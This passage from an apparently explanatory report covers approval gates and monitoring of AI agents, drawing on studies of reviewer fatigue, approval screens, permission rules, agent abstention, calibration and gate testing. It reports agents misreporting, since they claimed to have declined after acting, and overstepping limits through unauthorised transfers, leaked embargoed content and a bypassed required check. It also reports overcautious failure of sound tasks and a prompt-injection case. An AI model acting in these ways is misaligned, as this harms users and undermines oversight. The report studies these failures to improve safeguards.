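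Too many requests can also lead people to remove the gate. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not give the user enough information to judge the command's effects. Some reports had both problems.

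#### Approving more over time

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same decline over months instead of minutes. They examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code changes from AI agents in open-source projects during 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early part of each person's record to 36.8% in the late part. Most of the other reviews were comments that did not formally ask for changes. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because work was piling up.

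Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back on comments. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The agents were updated during the study, and the researchers did not measure the code's quality.

They also looked at reviews of human-written changes in the same projects. Approval of those changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. So reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything, but they may have become more lenient towards agents, or the agents may have improved. Separating the two explanations would require checking a sample of the approved changes for faults to see whether reviewers were missing more of them.

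The researchers suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals. Neither requires many resources, but the study did not test them.

### Showing people the consequences

Even an attentive reviewer can wrongly approve a request if it leaves out the information needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would violate the user's instruction.

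The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
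| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed the user's original restriction verbatim and described the pending action, such as sending the auditor an attachment drawn from raw invoice rows. It linked this description to the events behind it, and the reviewer decided whether the action would break the restriction.

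Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts reduced approved violations by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may have made no difference. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved the same number with either screen, 7 of 30.

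An approval based on the short description multiplied the odds of a violation by 0.60 (a likelihood ratio of 55.0/91.7). With the consequence screen, an approval multiplied them by 0.28 (24.2/85.8), so it was much stronger evidence that an action was safe. A refusal multiplied the odds by about 5.4 with either screen. These figures come from people who made only 12 decisions each, half of which involved violations on average. They are weak evidence about how someone would answer the fiftieth request of the day when nearly all the earlier ones were harmless.

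The screen also depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test without people, it detected 89.2% of violations. When the software blocked actions by itself, harmful outcomes fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent and from 58 to 7 on another. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. People have little need to review violations that software can establish this reliably. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending them the cases where the record is incomplete, with the missing evidence clearly marked, but have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice an incorrect summary.

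People can also judge the effects of many commands at once. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end of the session. It interrupts the user earlier only for sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions. The user makes one decision about actual changes instead of many guesses about commands, but still has to read through the changes.

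### Letting users write the rules in advance

Another way to reduce interruptions is to have people set the agent's permissions before it starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

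The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten for human approval, including all seven that went too far. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model checks first | User's own rules |
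|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had the least protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action, with an interval from 8.1 to 32.1. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model, but this difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed nearly all the necessary actions.

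The rules gave so little protection because 114 of the 140 were "ask", which only postponed the decision. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions beyond the task that went ahead in this group. When asked to approve 56 actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, they allowed 24.

Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited more people for the rules group alone. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the gap between writing rules and approving every action was larger, at 25 points, although only 16 of them had written rules. Some of the approvals also may not have been mistakes, since an action can go beyond the original task and still be welcome. All 31 people in the rules group who had to decide whether the assistant could phone the airport allowed it.

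Of 35 people, 23 chose "ask" for actions that involved private information, which is harder to defend. Every such action went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything the task needed. People may have chosen "ask" because the category was broad and they did not know what would come up. Narrower rules, such as allowing messages to a named person and asking about everybody else, might be easier to commit to.

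A refusal also needs a clear scope. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued in a different way. He could not tell whether the new approach complied with his decision. A gate should let people specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out an entire approach.

### Attention as a limited budget

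Each request uses some of the attention that a later and more dangerous one may need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled the consequences with 125 actions by coding agents. A model scored each action for risk, and the gate sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer and let the rest through. The reviewer is perfect up to a capacity of C cases. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each case, down to a minimum of 20%. For the nth case:

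reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the gate sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A gate that sends too few cases to a human reviewer lets dangerous actions through unseen. But increasing the amount of human review can also make a system less safe, because a reviewer who gets too many cases tires and approves dangerous actions.

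This result follows from the fatigue that Turan assumed rather than measured in people. Two-thirds of the actions were also dangerous enough to need approval or a block, far more than in ordinary work. The best shares in the table are therefore no guide for a real gate, because using them there would have people reading mostly harmless requests.

Suppose, as in Anthropic's test, that reviewers catch 5% of dangerous actions when they see every action and 17% when they see only a few. They would then catch more from the shorter list as long as it contained more than 5/17, or about 29%, of the dangerous actions. The first stage of Claude Code's classifier flagged 93% of overeager actions and 8.5% of harmless ones. If the gate sent only flagged actions to reviewers, they would catch roughly 16% of the dangerous ones, rather than 5%.

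Even 16% is very poor, so sending fewer requests is not enough. In Yan's experiment, people who received 10 requests instead of 18 approved slightly more of the actions that went beyond the task (46% against 40%), so a modest cut in a short series did not make them more careful. The gate should block plainly dangerous actions itself and ask people only about decisions that depend on the user's wishes or risk irreversible harm. Developers want much the same, and in the survey of 203, 65% wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, while 57% wanted it to check when their instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

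### How long to wait for an answer

The median review time with the consequence screen was 33 seconds. At that rate, 200 requests would take nearly two hours, while 17 would take about nine minutes. Participants in Yan's study who judged every action spent about eight seconds on each. Designers can use such figures to check whether reviewers have enough time for the planned number of requests.

Reading is often a small part of the delay, though. In the later reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, the median wait was 13.5 hours. Approval that slow may be acceptable for a proposed code change, but it would be useless in an emergency.

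Suppose the hospital program has had two positive checks and has no automatic checks left to run. As before, the probability of an attack is 39%, and disconnecting now has an expected loss of 54.7 units. A technician who could say for certain whether the attack was real would remove that loss, so the answer is worth waiting for as long as a real attack would do less than 139 units of damage in the meantime (54.7/0.393). At 7 units a minute, that is about 20 minutes.

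Real technicians make mistakes. If this one were as accurate as the reviewers with the consequence screen, missing 24.2% of attacks and raising false alarms 14.2% of the time, the program should wait only about 10 minutes for an answer before disconnecting. If the hospital usually needs longer than that to reach a technician, the program should not wait at all.

A time limit should also leave enough time to read the evidence. A technician who picks up the phone with 15 seconds left is likely to approve whatever the program recommends, and the hospital will have a record of human approval without much judgement behind it.

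### Requiring two people

Some AI systems identify people remotely from their physical features, for example by matching a face on camera against a database. Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, an organisation will not be allowed to act on such a match until at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are some of the most consequential uses of the technology. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

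The rule works like two-of-two voting between channels, so it makes wrongful actions rarer and wrongful holds more common. Suppose each reviewer confirms 24.2% of wrong matches and 85.8% of right ones, the rates for violations and legitimate requests with the consequence screen. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 5.9% of wrong matches, but also only 74% of right ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will confirm 12.5% of wrong matches, about twice as many as with independent errors. A second reviewer also helps little if both are inattentive. Two reviewers who each missed dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers would together approve 75% of them, even if their errors were independent.

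The law requires separate confirmations but does not ensure that they are independent. Its preamble allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Automatic records of the separate confirmations may also be sufficient, but these would not show whether the second person had simply trusted the first.

Two reviewers who reach their own conclusions can still be misled by the same evidence. A face search returns the most similar faces in a database, so an innocent person who closely resembles the suspect may convince both reviewers. A second officer looking at Petrov's screen in 1983 would have seen the same false report of five missiles. The second reviewer adds more by checking different evidence, such as whether the matched person was in another city at the time. It also helps if the second reviewer doesn't work for the first and decides before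 learning the first one's answer or the system's confidence score.

The Act also requires overseers to be able to override the system and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. Awareness may not help much, since developers who knew of incidents often approved actions without close review. An organisation can measure how much the second reviewer adds by mixing known false matches into the reviewers' work and counting how many each reviewer misses and how many both miss.

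## Whether an AI model can judge for itself when to wait

An AI agent might also hold back without a reviewer or a separate checker. To do so, it has to notice that its evidence is insufficient, state its confidence accurately, and stop. Experiments published in 2026 tested these abilities separately, and agents that had one often lacked another.

Noticing a gap in the evidence helps only if the agent can fill it. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan argue in *Before Agents Decide* (2026) that longer reasoning cannot replace a fact the agent has never looked up. An agent told to cancel a flight and rebook should first check whether the next flight has a free seat, and the system has to give it a tool for doing so.

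### Noticing that a task should not go ahead

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail. The agent should carry out the sound task and refuse or ask when given the other, which has a flaw such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or two records that disagree about which version of a document is approved. It gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

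| Developer | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 39.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 59.4%, Sonnet 4.6 53.4%, Haiku 4.5 49.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 52.5%, GPT-5 49.6%, GPT-5.4 48.7%, GPT-OSS 120B 46.2%, GPT-5.2 42.9%, GPT-5.1 40.6%, GPT-4o 33.0% |
| Chinese developers | GLM-5 47.8%, MiniMax M2.5 41.9%, DeepSeek V3.2 41.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.9%, Kimi K2.5 33.4% |

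On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the flawed ones. They did best when they lacked a tool they needed (67% of pairs) and worst when pieces of evidence conflicted (28%). They were no more cautious when a task involved changing something, such as deleting a file, declining 63% of these flawed tasks and 62% of those that only required a report.

Some agents stopped only after they had already acted. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs on flawed tasks, the agent went ahead and then told the user that it had declined. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten runs on flawed tasks that involved a change. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have refused, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account did not have enough money.

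When the flaw came to light only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the result that revealed it, so lack of information does not explain most of the failures. Some agents mentioned the problem and carried on. GPT-5.4, for example, read out a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then reproduced the protected content.

The test dates from May 2026, so it does not cover later models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Among the models tested, newer Claude models handled flawed tasks better than their predecessors by 13 percentage points, and newer Gemini models by 22. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more of the sound tasks but did worse on the flawed ones. Greater ability therefore does not automatically bring better restraint, but the gains at Anthropic and Google suggest that developers can improve restraint.

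### Stating confidence accurately

An agent that could accurately estimate its chance of success could wait whenever that chance was too low. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. They had a fresh copy of the same model estimate the probability of success before the work began, during it, and after reviewing the finished code. In another version of the final review, the model had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

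The last three columns of this table show how well the estimates separated successes from failures. They give the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after review | Before work | After review | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
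| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% | 64% |

All three models were far too confident after reviewing the code. Gemini's estimates also contained almost no information about which attempts had worked. The models' estimates seemed slightly better before they saw any code, perhaps because a plausible solution is reassuring even when it is wrong. But with only 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

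Looking for bugs gave the best calibration, partly because it lowered the estimates, which helps any model that is too optimistic. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this was the only effect. Its estimates fell by 11 percentage points on code that worked and 12 on code that failed, so they became more realistic on average but no better at separating the two. Applying a standard statistical correction to the original estimates cut the typical gap between estimated and actual success to about 1 point, compared with 30 after the search for bugs.

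The second reason is that the search sometimes found real faults. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed code and 5 on working code, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, although these differences could be due to chance. In one case, the code was a one-line fix that had failed. Its estimated chance of being right was 85% after an ordinary review but 25% after the bug search, which found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

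A gate that accepted any code the model rated at least 70% likely to work would have accepted 72% of the failed attempts with ordinary reviews and 45% with bug searches. The bug searches were a large improvement for about 30 cents more per task, but 45% is still far too many for a gate.

Doubts that arose during the work also did little to distinguish runs that would fail from runs that would succeed. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell by similar amounts in both groups. A gate that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have stopped many successful runs.

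### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step of a text-based game how likely it was to finish the task. After each attempt, the training rewarded every one of these statements according to the result:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated probability, and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The model's average score is highest when it states the true probability. If the true probability is 20%, stating 20% gives an average score of 0.84, while stating 90% gives 0.35.

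In a game of household tasks, training reduced the average gap between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12, depending on the training version. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. But much of the improvement came from learning that it usually failed. Its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, and an agent that always stated its overall success rate would have had almost no gap.

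The agent also became better at recognising, from its first step, which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second game, that ability improved in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole attempt.

Before work starts, a gate could use such an agent's confidence to decide which tasks to give to a person. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, 56–66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49% before training; overall, 20% of attempts succeeded. The results give less reason to trust the agent's confidence partway through a task, when a gate must decide whether to allow a particular deletion. The model tested was also small, and larger ones may learn more.

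### Settling early on one interpretation

An agent may seem sure because it settled on one interpretation of the task early and then looked only for evidence that supported it. If several runs of the same task settle on the same interpretation, a gate that compares them will find agreement even if that interpretation is wrong.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this inside Llama-3.1-70B. They ran the model ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for facts, and compared its internal activity across runs at the fourth step. When the activity was more similar, the number of steps tended to vary less (a correlation of −0.35). Much of this correlation arose because the runs had found the same documents. After the researchers accounted for the full text the model had read, internal activity added almost nothing to predictions of how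 much the number of steps would vary.

The measure did not indicate whether the model was right. It was about as high for 21 questions that the model kept getting wrong, usually with the same answer, as for 62 that it nearly always got right. The model was consistently wrong on about a quarter of the questions in these two groups combined.

Mehta and Datta also told the model at the third step to commit to one strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than when it received an irrelevant instruction of the same length, but its accuracy did not improve. A designer could measure this variation to find tasks where more checking is worthwhile, but should not treat agreement between runs as permission to act.

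### Stopping because of a judgement

An agent may correctly assess its evidence and still not act on that assessment. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions with a search tool that sometimes returned unrelated text. At each step, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the latest result was useful. When the tool was failing, the copies called its results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer in at most 7% of cases. The rest of the time, they mostly kept searching until they ran out of actions.

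Larger models did this too. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions but stopped to answer only one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right on 114. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that, without help, decided when to stop partly in line with the evidence.

The researchers first tried giving the models more information. When told how many actions they had, the smaller models waited until the last one to answer. With 16 actions instead of 8, they answered on the sixteenth and ran roughly twice as many searches, but got no more answers right. Putting the stopping rule in the instructions only partly worked. Showing the smaller models a running count of useless results did not get them to stop based on that count.

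A reasoning mode made Qwen3-32B stop much sooner but did not improve its judgment about when to stop. When the search tool recovered after two failures, the model still answered 47% of the questions before seeing any real results.

The researchers then had the surrounding program enforce the rule. After five consecutive useless results, it removed every option except giving an answer. This table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six patterns of tool failure and recovery:

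| Model | No help | Told how many actions it has | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | – | 59.8% |

The enforced rule helped every model in the table, though telling the models their limit often worked about as well, and for Qwen2.5-7B much better. The two approaches differ mainly in delay, because an agent that waits for its deadline uses all the time it has, while the enforced rule stopped at the same point however much time was allowed. Under the rule, as in Wald's test, one bad result counts as weak evidence and a run of them as strong evidence.

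The rule still relies on the agent's own judgements. If these are right 97% of the time and errors are independent, the agent will correctly label five useless results in a row 86% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tested results that were on topic but lacked the needed fact, and accuracy fell to 76% for some models. At that accuracy, an agent would label five in a row correctly only 25% of the time. The rule can also make the agent give up just before a tool recovers, so a designer has to adjust the limit of five to suit the tool.

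A designer should not copy the last step of this rule into a gate. Making an agent answer a quiz question from memory does little harm, but making it delete a database on the same basis could be disastrous. If further checks stop helping before an irreversible action, the system should fall back on its default or ask for help.

### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also write documents describing when their models should hold back. These documents affect behaviour only as far as the developer manages to train the model to follow them, whereas a gate blocks the action itself.

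Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) that Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked. It also should not undermine people with proper authority who tell it to stop. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on controlling side effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while keeping those effects under control.

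Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its own AI models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft runs to 37 pages and should guide development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft puts human control above finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

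#### When to ask

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to ask when they are unsure what the user intends. Anthropic wants Claude to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but not to check in more than necessary on simple tasks. OpenAI tells its models to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask questions "as appropriate".

Neither phrase sets a threshold, so the model has to decide when a request is ambiguous enough. The models in AgentAbstain did this badly, handling only about 40% of pairs correctly when the flaw was missing, ambiguous or conflicting information. A developer or a business using the model could make the instruction more precise by listing actions that always require a question, such as deleting data when the user has not named the exact target.

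#### Distrusting a persuasive argument

A model may also talk itself into a drastic action, or someone else may persuade it to take one. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's commitment to safety to withstand "attempts by people to convince Claude that harmful behavior is justified". They say Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning. They generally prefer judgement to rules, but favour firm rules where mistakes are severe, where judgement may be unreliable, or where flexibility would encourage manipulation.

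OpenAI's Model Spec warns that a third party may mislead an agent, for example with malicious instructions hidden in a website. Microsoft's requirement to fail rather than work around the rules would apply even to a model that had found a good reason for an exception.

A model can be wrong to act on a convincing argument for drastic action, even if it finds no mistake in the argument, because bad arguments that look convincing may be more common than good ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a drastic action is justified in one session in 10,000, and that the model always finds a convincing argument for it in those sessions. Suppose also that manipulation or faulty reasoning produces an equally convincing argument in one session in 1,000. Only about 9% of the convincing arguments would then be right.

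### Restraint inside the model or outside it

One advantage of training restraint into the model is that the agent can use everything it has read. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive tool output, so it may be unable to detect that two records conflict. An agent can also prevent a problem by changing the order of its steps, for instance by looking for a new seat before it cancels the old one. A gate that checks one command at a time may not flag the cancellation. Restraint in the model also works where nobody thought to install a gate.

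When a model judges for itself when to wait, it produces both the plan and the doubts about it, so a misunderstanding can affect both. In AgentAbstain, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required check by using a different tool. A gate that blocked any transfer without a verification record would have stopped the $500 transfers, whatever the models had concluded. A designer can also adjust and test such a rule without retraining the model.

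Restraint that is too strong does harm as well. Anthropic writes in the constitution that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", and the two best models in AgentAbstain show how much caution can cost. They handled almost the same share of pairs correctly, but in different ways:

| Model | Sound tasks failed | Flawed tasks mishandled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.5% | 34.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.5% | 21.0% |

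Half the tasks in the test had a flaw, far more than in ordinary work. If only 20 tasks in 1,000 were flawed, Claude would mishandle about three fewer flawed tasks than Gemini but fail about 137 more sound ones. Its caution would be worthwhile only if mishandling a flawed task were about 50 times as bad as failing a sound one. That may be true of payments or patient records, but hardly of drafting a report. Some of the failures on sound tasks were probably mistakes rather than refusals, so caution may not account for all 137 extra failures.

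A system can use both kinds of restraint. As with any two checks, combining them helps most if they fail on different tasks, but each also blocks some sound tasks, and those add up.

A designer can limit the damage from a model's poor self-assessment by letting that assessment make the gate stricter but never more lenient. If the agent outputs a conflict warning or a request to wait, the gate should hold the action and run another check. If it outputs a confidence of 95%, the gate should still run all its usual checks. Needless doubts will cause some wrongful holds, which the designer can count and reduce, but misplaced confidence will not remove a check that could have prevented irreversible harm.

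## Testing a gate before and after it goes into use

A gate's design does not reveal how often it will err. Only tests can, and their results are easy to misread if they shrink to a single number. Four measures belong together:

- wrongful actions, as a share of the actions that should not have gone ahead
- wrongful holds, as a share of the actions that should have
- the spread of delays in cases where the action was needed
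- total expected loss, which adds up the harm from both errors and from the delays

The spread of delays matters because an average can hide the worst cases. Suppose two gates each delay needed actions by an average of five minutes. The first always takes five minutes, while the second takes one minute in 95% of cases and 81 minutes in the rest. If damage grows steadily, both delays cause the same harm on average. But if ransomware reaches the hospital's backups after half an hour, the first gate always releases the action in time, while the second releases it too late in one attack in 20.

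Average delay leaves out needed actions that the gate never approves, so a gate that refuses the difficult ones looks faster than one that eventually approves them. A designer can avoid this by reporting the share of all needed actions that went ahead within, say, 5, 15 and 30 minutes.

### Why high accuracy can mean little

Suppose AI agents propose 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. Suppose also that a gate misses 17% of the dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones, which are the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode.

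| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | about 400 | about 483 |
| Passed | 17 | about 99,500 | about 99,517 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The gate classifies 99.6% of the actions correctly. A gate that passed everything would classify 99.9% correctly, so having no gate is better when measured by accuracy.

The 0.4% false-alarm rate is also misleading because it sounds negligible, yet harmless actions are so common that only about one block in six stops anything dangerous. This share depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are. It would be about two in three if one action in 100 were dangerous, and only about one in 50 if one in 10,000 were. In a test where half the cases are dangerous, 99.5% of the same gate's blocks would be correct, but that figure is almost useless for predicting what users will experience.

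A gate can be worth having even if most of its blocks are wrong. Suppose it misses 17 of 100 dangerous actions and wrongly holds 400 safe ones. If a dangerous action does 500 units of harm and a wrongful hold does 1, the gate cuts the loss from 50,000 units to (17 × 500) + (400 × 1), or 8,900. But people who see about five wrongful blocks for every right one may start to override them without reading. If they overrode nine blocks in ten, the loss would rise to about 46,000.

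### Reading a curve of delay against false alarms

Each setting of a gate's threshold gives a different delay in real emergencies and a different number of false alarms. Plotting one against the other gives a curve. The hospital's CUSUM monitor, for example, has these points on its curve:

| Average time between false alarms | Detection delay |
|---|---|
| 3.5 days | 25 minutes |
| 35 days | 34 minutes |
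| 350 days | 42 minutes |

One monitor is better than another, whatever the losses are, if its curve shows a shorter delay at every false-alarm rate. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how many false alarms the hospital can tolerate. A hospital that compares two products at their factory settings can pick the wrong one, since one may seem faster only because its maker chose a lower threshold.

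The slope of the curve shows how much delay is added by making false alarms rarer. Moving from one false alarm every 3.5 days to one every 35 days prevents nine in each 35-day period. If each would have led to a wrongful disconnection, that avoids 810 units of harm. The change also delays the response to each real attack by about 8.5 minutes, which adds roughly 60 units at 7 units a minute, so it is worthwhile unless the hospital suffers more than 13 attacks in that period. Moving again to one false alarm every 350 days adds the same delay per attack but avoids only 81 units every 35 days, so it is worthwhile if there is one attack in that time but not if there are two.

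### How many cases a test needs

The gate missed nine of only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, rather than the measured 17%. This range is a 95% Wilson interval, the method *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) mainly uses for testing AI agents. In the example above, between 9 and 30 dangerous actions could get through instead of 17.

The 0.4% error rate comes from 10,000 harmless actions and is much more precise, with a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%. So Anthropic's test measured the less harmful error far better than the more harmful one. This is common because ordinary work includes many harmless actions and very few dangerous ones.

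Showing that an error is very rare takes a large test. If a gate fails at a rate r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is

(1 − r)ⁿ

A gate that fails on average once in 1,000 cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. A designer who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. The gate also has to be considerably better than this standard to have a good chance of passing the test. One that fails once in 2,000 cases has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure.

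In a test of how often the gate misses dangerous actions, all 3,000 cases have to be dangerous. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, collecting that many from ordinary work would take about 3 million actions. Designers often write variations on known attacks instead, but 100 rewordings of each of 30 attacks are not 3,000 independent cases, because a gate that misses one version of an attack will probably miss many of the others.

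#### Stopping a test early

Wald's sequential test can shorten a test of a gate, just as it shortens the checks a gate runs. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in an AI agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per task. This is about right if the earlier rate was 90% and the tester knows it precisely. A set of 50 tasks would need 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 per run, that would cost $25,000 to $75,000 every time somebody changed the agent.

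In Bhardwaj's experiments, with five models and three kinds of work, the sequential test needed 78% fewer runs. For planning, the paper assumes a smaller saving of about half. The 7,605 runs cost $227 in total, so the experiments show the saving on cheap, simple tasks. The method can also return "inconclusive" instead of pass or fail. Tests of a gate need this third verdict, because a test that stops when the money runs out has not shown that the gate is safe.

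Sequential testing can reject a bad gate after far fewer cases than it needs to approve a very good one. Suppose a designer tests whether a gate fails once in 1,000 cases or once in 10,000, with a 5% limit on each error. A gate that fails once in 100 cases will fail twice in the first 200 on average, and two early failures are enough to reject it. A gate that never fails needs about 3,300 cases to be approved, because each success is only slightly more likely at the lower failure rate than at the higher one.

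#### Looking for weak spots

A tester can also choose each case based on earlier results. If a gate misses a command that deletes a shared branch, it makes sense to try more deletions. Ordinary statistical methods do not allow for this, but *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that do, using the betting method behind e-values.

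Suppose a designer promises that a gate is right at least 95% of the time on every common kind of action. An auditor suspects that it does worse on deletions, so she starts with one unit of money and bets that the gate is right on only half of them. Each wrong verdict multiplies her money by 0.5/0.05, or 10, and each right one by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. If the gate is wrong, then right, then wrong again, she has about 53 units. If the promise were true, her chance of ever reaching 20 units would be at most 5%, so these three cases are enough to reject the promise.

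The auditor can switch to another kind of action after any result and can stop at any time. But the auditor must draw cases at random within each kind, and no kind can be rarer than a limit fixed in advance. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, audits were sometimes conclusive after only 20 cases.

The method can't estimate the average error rate, because the auditor deliberately looks for difficult cases. Passing is also weaker evidence than failing, because a poor search can miss weak spots. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing can certify the whole system only if the auditor would eventually find any weak spot that exists, and only as the search budget grows without limit.

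### From recorded cases to a randomised trial

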